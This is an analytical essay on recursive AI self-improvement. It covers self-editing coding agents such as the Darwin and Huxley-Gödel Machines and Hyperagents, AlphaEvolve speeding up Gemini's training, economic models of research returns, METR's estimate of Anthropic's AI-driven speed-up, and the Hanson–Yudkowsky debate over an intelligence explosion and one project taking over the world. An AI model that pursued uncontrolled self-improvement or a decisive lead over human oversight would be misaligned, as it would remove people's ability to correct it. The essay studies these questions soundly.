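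Some of the gains carried over to other models and tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot set, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the two Claude models' Polyglot scores by only slightly more than one point each. Its improvements may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

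### Choosing parents by their descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) found that a coding agent's benchmark score often doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement, and proposed judging each agent by the scores of all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 100, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its descendants solve 50 of 100. A has the better score, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually create the next agent from B's line, which has solved 74 of 160 tasks, compared with 50 of 160 for A's. The system draws a random estimate of each line's true success rate, based on that line's record, and picks the line with the highest estimate. Estimates vary more for lines with few tests, so the system still picks those lines sometimes.

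Under certain assumptions, a system that had access to the true long-term value of each line of agents could act as a Gödel machine would, because it could identify the changes that help in the long run. The real system can only estimate that value from the descendants produced so far. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it reached 56.7% in about 517 hours of processor time, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in about 1,231 hours. The scores differ by only two tasks, so the reduction in processor time is the stronger result. An agent that evolved with the small model GPT-5-mini also matched the best verified results of human-designed agents when it was run with GPT-5 on a related set of tasks.

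*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing parents and gave the agents better information for each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine may also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at a task alongside one by an agent from another line. These attempts come from tests already run, so using them requires no extra testing.

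Comparing two failed tasks can narrow down the cause. If a failed task depends on eight features of the agent's code and one is faulty, a random guess finds the fault one time in eight. If a second task fails because of the same fault and depends on only two of those features, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help in a simplified model. But the model assumes that the comparisons are sound, and in practice two failures may have different causes. In their simulations, the researchers also chose how much better the new kinds of edit were at fixing faults, so only tests on real tasks can show whether the advantage exists.

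In those tests, changing only the surrounding software, or harness, raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. The same harness scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model. This is strong evidence that a good harness can carry over to another model, although scores near 100% leave little room to measure further improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's two successors had better methods for improving agents, but people made the methods better, so at this level M was still partly a group of researchers. They changed the rule for choosing parents in one successor and the information used for edits in the other, while the agents changed their own tools and working methods.

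### Making the improvement procedure editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves more of this work into the program. It combines a "task agent", which carries out tasks, and a "meta agent", which edits both agents, in one program that can rewrite any of its own code. Jenny Zhang also led the study on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The first meta agent had two tools and was told little more than to modify any part of the code.

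This freedom brought no advantage in coding. With the same settings as before, the new system went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot set, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%. The freedom was more useful for tasks that require different skills from editing code, since an agent that gets better at judging papers doesn't become a better programmer as a result.

One such task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The best agents reached a median accuracy of 71% over five runs, compared with 59% for a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task, though the difference was not statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would score about 50%, so part of the improvement came from learning how to format answers. On another task, designing rewards to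 train a simulated four-legged robot, the median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward.

#### Did it get better at improving?

The most informative experiment in this section separates skill at improving from skill at the task. Zhang and colleagues took programs that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. They then measured how much the best of these improved on the starting one:

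| What they transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the evolved task agent | 0.10 |
| Only the evolved meta agent | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The evolved meta agent accounted for almost all the benefit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's editors, even those that people had adapted to the two earlier tasks, had a median gain of zero on the new task. So the hyperagents had become better at improving other agents, and this skill carried over to a different kind of task.

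The new skills were fairly ordinary and would help with almost any project. Without being told to, the programs had built a record of which changes raised the score and a memory for lessons learned. For example, one program stored a note that an earlier version judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, and that a later version was better balanced, so the next step should combine their strengths.

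The gain is again large partly because the starting grader scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, so fixing the format would raise its score a lot at once. Even so, the original meta agent usually failed to make that fix in 50 attempts.

A longer experiment gives less support for compounding. Zhang and colleagues let the whole system, including the meta agent, continue to change for 200 rounds on the grading task. Programs with earlier experience reached a median accuracy of 64%, and those starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have saved time more than it raised final accuracy. Starting from a good human-designed grader, the system improved its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

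In these experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed. The researchers also made an early attempt to let the program change how it chooses parents, which would move part of J inside the system. They say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other systems change different parts of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which mainly changes T by modifying its tools while working on a task, without a separate training run. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* discusses Dream-RSI, which changes one part of M. It improves its strategy for exploring by replaying past discoveries, but leaves the coding agent itself unchanged.

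### AlphaEvolve and its own training

None of these coding agents changed the language model. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, indirectly affected the training of such a model. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, describes a loop in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and a database keeps good and varied versions as starting points for further changes. A person has to supply the test and usually a first version of the program.

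AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method takes. AlphaTensor's method uses even fewer, but it doesn't work for complex numbers. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

AlphaEvolve also worked on kernels, the short programs that carry out a model's heaviest calculations on AI chips. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made one important kernel 23% faster on average. Using the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped to train the successors of the models it runs on.

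This feedback loop is real but weak. A 1% saving would end a 90-day training run about 22 hours early. The next model would train faster but be no better at proposing programs, unless Google used the saved time for more training. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* draws the same distinction between more efficient training and new capabilities. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each cycle takes months.

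AlphaEvolve mainly changes solutions. It can also revise the instructions it gives to its language models, which is a small change to M, but people write a new J for each problem. The system needs thousands of model outputs per problem, and each test can take hours on many chips. Google was willing to pay for this because a faster kernel saves money every time a model runs.

### Learned learning rules

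One of Hanson's readers asked whether an AI could do the tinkering that people did to build AlphaGo Zero. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) automated part of that tinkering, designing the rule for how a network learns from its experience.

In AlphaGo Zero, people chose this rule, including the targets the network learned to match. In the new system, a second network sets the targets. It takes an agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards, and calculates what the agent should have predicted and which actions it should make more likely. The agent also makes some predictions to which people assign no meaning in advance, so the second network can learn what to use them for.

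The system trains the second network by having many agents learn to play many games with the current rule. It then works out how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' later rewards, adjusts the rule accordingly, and repeats. Developing one such rule on 57 Atari games took about 64 hours on 1,024 chip cores.

The resulting rule did better on those games than the published human-designed methods, including MuZero. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to develop it. A second rule, developed on 103 games and other tasks, did better still on several new tests. The gains therefore carried over to new problems, as we would want from a better M.

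The system changed M at a deeper level than the coding agents did, because the rule affects how a network acquires all its skills. But the process that found the rule stayed the same. People designed the method for adjusting the rule, the general form of the agents and the collection of games, and the game scores served as J. A better rule produces better players, but those players don't help to find the next rule, so the learning method improves automatically but not recursively.

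### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, had proposed automating the whole of this work in *AI-GAs* (2019). His description of the usual approach to AI is close to Hanson's. Researchers find useful building blocks one at a time and will eventually have to fit a great many of them together, which Clune thought might be extremely difficult. He suggested that a machine should search for the complete design instead. It would have to search for three things:

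- the structure of the networks
- the rules by which they learn
- the environments in which they learn

Clune's main evidence that this can work is biological evolution, a simple process that eventually produced human intelligence. It is good evidence that such a search can succeed, but we can learn little from it about the resources the search would need, since evolution used billions of years and an entire planet. Clune accepted that his approach would need a great deal of computing, but he expected researchers to reduce the amount by starting from better designs than evolution had and by learning which changes are worth trying.

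Parts of Clune's programme now exist separately. Oh and colleagues automated the search for learning rules, and models such as Absolute Zero generate some of their own training material by setting themselves problems. The coding agents search over the software around a finished network. That software was not one of Clune's three parts, but it is much easier to change.

The money and time needed to evaluate J explain much of this pattern. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing 80 candidates was affordable. If each candidate were a new way of training a language model, each test would need a new training run. Even for the small copy of GPT-2 that *nanoGPT* trains, 80 consecutive runs on eight processors would take nearly eleven months. Ideas could be tested on still smaller models, but that would require evidence that what helps a small model also helps a large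 one.

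## Would the improvements compound or run out?

AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini, which shortened Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini. Hanson described loops like this in *Fund UberTool?* (2008), one of the essays in his debate with Yudkowsky. In his terms, one tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second, and a chain of such links can lead back to its starting point. When the chain is short and the links are strong, its tools may all improve quickly together.

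Hanson thought these bursts usually run out soon. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate. He imagined a company called UberTool that asks an investor to fund such a burst. It would keep its tools to itself and use them to improve one another until it could enter and dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, and Hanson asked what could convince the investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

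The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case that improvements would compound in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be. A machine that scores 100 might design one that scores 110, followed by machines that score 111 and 111.1. If each gain kept being a tenth of the one before, every machine would be better than its maker, but the scores would never reach 112.

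Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is mainly about this gap. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Some of his evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and evolution produced the difference within a few million years, apparently without needing ever more selection for each gain. It did so without reinvestment, since apes did not design their smarter descendants, whereas AI developers could use their systems to design better ones. Yudkowsky argued that if returns are good enough for steady progress without reinvestment, progress should accelerate with it.

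The growth of the human brain is only one case, and Hanson attributes most of the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture. If he is right, that growth is weaker evidence of how much a better brain helps. Yudkowsky wanted people on every side to write down the returns they expected, so that others could check them against history.

### Gains that shrink and gains that grow

The simplest model has one number, k, which is the size of each round's gain compared with the one before. Suppose the first round gains 10 points:

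| Size of k | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | No limit |
| 1.1 at first, then 0.02 less each round | 59 | 123 | 182 | About 186 |

When k stays below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − k), which can still be large. With k = 0.98, it approaches 500 points. The last row shows the kind of burst Hanson described, in which gains grow for several rounds and then shrink as improvements get harder to find. After five rounds, its total is only two points behind that of the row whose gains never stop growing, so an investor couldn't tell from a few good rounds which pattern UberTool is following.

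The model leaves out how long each round takes. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years. Equal gains from each round would then be enough for an explosion. If rounds get longer, perhaps because each new meta-solver needs more testing, even growing gains may arrive slowly.

### When does research speed itself up?

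Economists have a standard way to ask whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI, starting from a model Charles Jones published in 1995. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, and most of his co-authors are academic economists.

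The model follows A, the efficiency of the methods for training AI. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing, A doubles. Better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In a simple version,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A^β rises, so progress slows.

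Now let AI systems do all the research, and suppose that each improvement cuts the cost of running a model as much as the cost of training one. The same computers can then run more AI researchers as A rises, so R grows in proportion to A:

growth rate of A = c × A^λ / A^β = c × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r, so growth accelerates when r > 1.

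If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers but makes each percentage gain only about 1.4 times as hard, so progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast. If the first doubling took a year, A would reach infinity under the formula after about 3.4 years, so some limit outside the formula would have to stop the growth. If λ is still 1 but β = 2, doubling A makes each percentage gain four times as hard, and progress falls to half its earlier speed.

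*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the workforce that builds better AI systems. The loop accelerates only if that workforce grows faster than the difficulty of its work, so the intelligence explosion Good described might not happen even if AI does all the research.

### What a bottleneck does to the condition

Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that R is proportional to the square root of their product. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, four times as many AI researchers produce only twice the research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ/2 − β), and acceleration requires r > 2 instead of r > 1. Progress in a field with r = 1.5 would therefore slow down, unless computing power grew as fast as the number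 of researchers.

Better methods might also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would loosen the limit. But the two inputs may be less interchangeable than the square root implies. If every idea needs one experiment and the computers are already busy, adding more AI researchers would lengthen the queue of experiments without speeding up progress.

A single step that people still have to do has a similar effect. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, one of which people spend deciding what to try. If AI does the other nine weeks 100 times as fast, the project takes 1.09 weeks, which is about nine times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster shortens the project only to 1.009 weeks, an 8% gain in speed. After the first large speedup, better AI hardly helps until it can also decide what to try.

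The same arithmetic applies to the software that researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, where AI is good at improving only one. If the parts cost the same at the start, reducing the cost of one to zero only halves the total. Some parts can also improve only so far. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", periods when each improvement speeds up the next until the part that AI is worse at improving limits progress.

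Whether these limits matter in practice depends on the numbers, and the best available numbers are poor.

### How strong are the returns?

Researchers have mostly estimated r from the history of ordinary software. In 2024, Ege Erdil and two colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI made the most detailed attempt. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, they found that the returns might be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence was not conclusive.

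A 2025 study by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research nonprofit, used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 58% chance of exceeding 1 and a 27% chance of exceeding 2, the threshold in the example with fixed computing power. Another Forethought report that year, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, found that past software progress was not enough to accelerate by itself. The case for an explosion therefore depends on what happens when AI labour contributes to that progress.

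That labour could be plentiful. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that only a few dozen top researchers may drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI that matched them. The article also cites a study based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson's own work allows for a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year. The wide range of these estimates mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the inputs.

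#### How much do experiments limit progress?

Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a product. It is therefore plausible that a shortage of computing could hold back a large AI workforce. But the heavy spending on experiments may also reflect how cheap computers were compared with researchers, in which case a lab with unlimited AI researchers might design fewer and better experiments.

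Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 by studying how leading labs changed their mix of staff and computing as prices changed. Labs could easily replace one with the other in one version of the analysis, but not in one that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

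Better methods may also require larger training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that methods for initial training had improved by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 doesn't change that until the lab gets more computers. A lab that tested every idea on small models might also miss the ones that matter most at full size.

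#### A rough calculation for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available evidence in one condition. They ask when AI progress would have enough feedback to keep accelerating even if no outside input grew, including human staff and computing power. The strength of the feedback loop is the product of three numbers, and it has to exceed 1:

(returns to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better methods on AI capability)

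They set the returns to research at 1, because methods had been improving about threefold a year and the inputs to research had been growing at about the same rate. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Tripling A adds about 7 points, which makes the last number about 6.5 in the logarithmic units they use. The middle number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

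To estimate the real effect, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey of Anthropic staff, who said AI made them about four times as productive. Over the same period, the company's models gained 16 points. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. They think even this is too high, because staff probably overestimate the benefit and their labour is only part of research.

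They conclude that the loop isn't strong enough yet, though it seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average, so the effect may have been much smaller early on and may be larger now.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. The paper uses an estimate that methods improve threefold a year, but it also lists an estimate of tenfold. Using the higher estimate would raise the returns to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the loop would pass it. If AI had made staff only twice as productive, the effect would be about 4% a point, and the loop would miss the threshold with either estimate. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose". METR also lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

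The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to become five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up research. Suppose growth in staff and computing would bring 10 points of progress a year by itself. With a loop of strength 0.5, those 10 points bring another 5, which bring another 2.5, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, as in the k model. A strength of 0.56 would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, and Naam's range would make it 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

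### Is AI research already speeding up?

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies' accounts of their own work. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* summarises the figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic accepts that these numbers probably overstate the gain, because producing more code doesn't necessarily improve its quality.

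Outside reviewers have criticized such surveys. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. The reviewers thought the staff survey provided little information about the risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much AI its researchers use. It said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending that much suggests that the researchers find AI useful, but the chart doesn't measure what OpenAI gained from it.

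The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has also classified GPT-6.2 Astra, again by its own assessment, as its first publicly deployed model with "High" ability at AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's framework, that level is roughly like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

#### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from METR's report of 5 November 2026, for which its researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores included three recent, unreleased models.

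After considering other evidence, METR estimated an overall speed-up of about two times compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. New methods can produce a jump. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But companies had been releasing those models for about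 a year before October 2025, so their first appearance doesn't explain the later change at Anthropic.

People still direct the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. In informal polls in October, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Exaggeration and a bottleneck may each explain part of the difference between that figure and the nearly twofold speedup in model improvement. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about twice as fast.

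The report has serious weaknesses as public evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR about the 80%.

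METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points. They also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

Anthropic's estimates had been rising before the report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times from the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 times was higher than the second because it included newer, unreleased models. The three figures therefore overlap too much to count as separate measurements.

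#### What a twofold speed-up implies

Many observers had expected less. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the simple model, that speedup requires a loop strength of about 0.4. The true strength could be higher, because part of the rise in scores comes from training compute, whose growth did not speed up. Naam's 0.1 to 0.2 looks too low for Anthropic, but a loop strength well below 1 is enough to explain what METR measured.

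The speed of progress over a single year can't show whether the loop has passed the threshold. With a strength of 0.5, progress would settle at about twice its old rate as long as staff and computing kept growing as before, while with a strength above 1, progress would keep getting faster. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

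Anthropic's own threshold for concern is AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said its models had not reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the report shows they have. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

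Comparable data from other companies would help, but Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that the leading labs don't systematically report how much of their research is done by AI or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. They also found no publicly described system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

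### Easy gains first

Even if AI research does speed up, the gains may come from improvements that people could have made with more time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and the remaining apples are harder to reach. More robots of the same height wouldn't help much, but a taller one could reach new apples. So the pace of progress depends on whether the easy gains that a lab gets from one model are enough to make the next model more capable.

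The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, gives some idea of how expensive improvements become once the easy ones have been made. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, and most of the time went to ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 to spend, they made only small contributions.

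AI also helps most where a computer can check the result, as with the solver-builders. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI methods, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress at other work. An AI might write better timetabling software every month, but the school would still need a full term to find out whether a timetable suited its pupils.

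But AI systems may also be getting better at choosing what to try. Anthropic compared its own Claude models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If that result holds for decisions about whole research programmes, and not just the next step, people will have to do a smaller part of the work.

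Improvements can also compound through revenue. A more capable model brings in more money, which pays for more computers to train a still more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the software loop, but it relieves the shortage of computing that would otherwise slow the software loop. The revenue loop depends on chips, electricity and permission to build, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. It also depends on investors, who still finance most of what AI labs spend.

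## What would each answer mean for how suddenly general AI arrives?

If AI research keeps accelerating, one project might leave everyone else behind, or the whole industry might speed up together. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), Hanson agrees with many people who worry about AI that change will be rapid once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it to happen across the world rather than inside one main system. Yudkowsky's foom requires both rapid progress and a single winner, so evidence of rapid progress supports only the first requirement.

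### The last tool

In 2017 Hanson described and rejected an argument for a sudden lead. According to that argument, if a few fairly obvious combinations of enough good tools could do almost every job in the economy as well as a person, the first team to find the last missing tool might have an enormous advantage over the rest of the world put together.

The size of the leap depends on how many jobs need the missing tool. Suppose there are 20 tools and everyone has the same 19. If every job requires all 20, AI can do none of the jobs until somebody finds the last tool, and then it can do all of them. If each job requires a random five of the 20, AI can already do three quarters of the jobs without it. The team that finds the tool would keep its lead only until someone else found or copied it.

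Hanson doesn't think simple combinations will ever be enough. Clemmensen's proposal avoids this objection because the last tool might be the meta-solver M, which could build the complicated combinations itself. Hanson would then need to argue that no single team could build M, or that other teams would soon have one too.

### Why Hanson expects many small steps

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. He says research on innovation clearly shows that most of the value of innovation usually comes from small advances. In his interview with AI Impacts, he gave the example of steam locomotives. Their record speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total. A large idea like Engelbart's also needs many small insights, which spread out its effects.

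The chance that AGI arrives soon depends heavily on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few big discoveries. Suppose AGI is 200 years away on average. If it requires one discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance is about 0.5% a year, or 5% over the next decade. If it requires 100 discoveries in sequence, each taking two years on average, it will usually arrive within a few decades of the 200-year mark, and the chance of it arriving in the next decade is practically zero. Hanson therefore thinks early preparation makes much more sense if progress is very lumpy.

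Hanson also proposed a test. Papers describing large advances should get more citations, so citations should be more unequal in a field with lumpier progress. But once researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the citations in most fields follow the same curve. A paper with 100 citations in a field that averages 10 is about as unusual as one with 400 in a field that averages 40. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields.

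This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Hanson himself lists nuclear weapons as an exceptionally large advance, but if every field has the same citation curve, nobody could have told from the curve that nuclear physics was different. He later added that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size, which would hide any difference between fields. He thought this unlikely and suggested looking at patents as well. Citations also miss work that companies and armies keep secret, which matters if the worry is that one of them could gain a lead without others knowing.

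Hanson also argues that a project can take over the world only if it innovates faster than everyone else combined, and they are trying to improve their software too. If the project sells its improvements, its rivals benefit, but if it keeps them to itself, it loses revenue that would help it grow. Hanson compares expecting one project to take over to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" is coming and imagining that a blacksmith will forge it in his workshop.

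Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, says that very lumpy advances, advances that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. If, for illustration, each had an independent one-in-twenty chance, all three would coincide once in 8,000 cases. But a reader pointed out that lumpiness and breadth probably go together, because the ability to self-improve would speed up progress. If half of all broad advances in this illustration were also very lumpy, the chance would rise to one in 800. Hanson's argument therefore depends heavily on the three being independent.

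### How smooth progress can produce a jump

Small steps can still add up to a sudden change. A reader of Hanson's essay gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many improvements added nothing to the explosive yield, because no device worked yet. Then the yield went from zero to the equivalent of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

Long tasks can have a similar threshold. Suppose a system must get every step of a job right, and its chance of success is the same at each step:

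| Success per step | 10-step job | 50-step job | 500-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Raising the success rate of each step by less than five percentage points takes the 50-step job from nearly hopeless to routine. But jobs cross their thresholds at different times, so change would be more gradual across a whole economy than in any one job. Systems that can notice and correct their mistakes would also make the thresholds less sharp.

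Hanson accepts that our ancestors passed a threshold like this when modest improvements in a few abilities let culture accumulate. This is a serious problem for any argument that small changes must have small effects. It is less of a problem for his view that gains spread, because people built culture by sharing it over many thousands of years.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further and treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, so that abilities rise sharply once a system has it. Automation could also arrive suddenly without such a threshold, if most of its cost is shared across many kinds of job. Imagine 1,000 kinds of job and a budget of $100 billion a year. If automating each kind costs $1 billion, companies automate 100 kinds a year for ten years. Now suppose they must first spend $900 billion on a general model, and then $100 million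 to adapt it to each kind of job. They automate nothing for nine years, then all 1,000 kinds in the tenth. The total cost and the yearly spending are the same in both cases.

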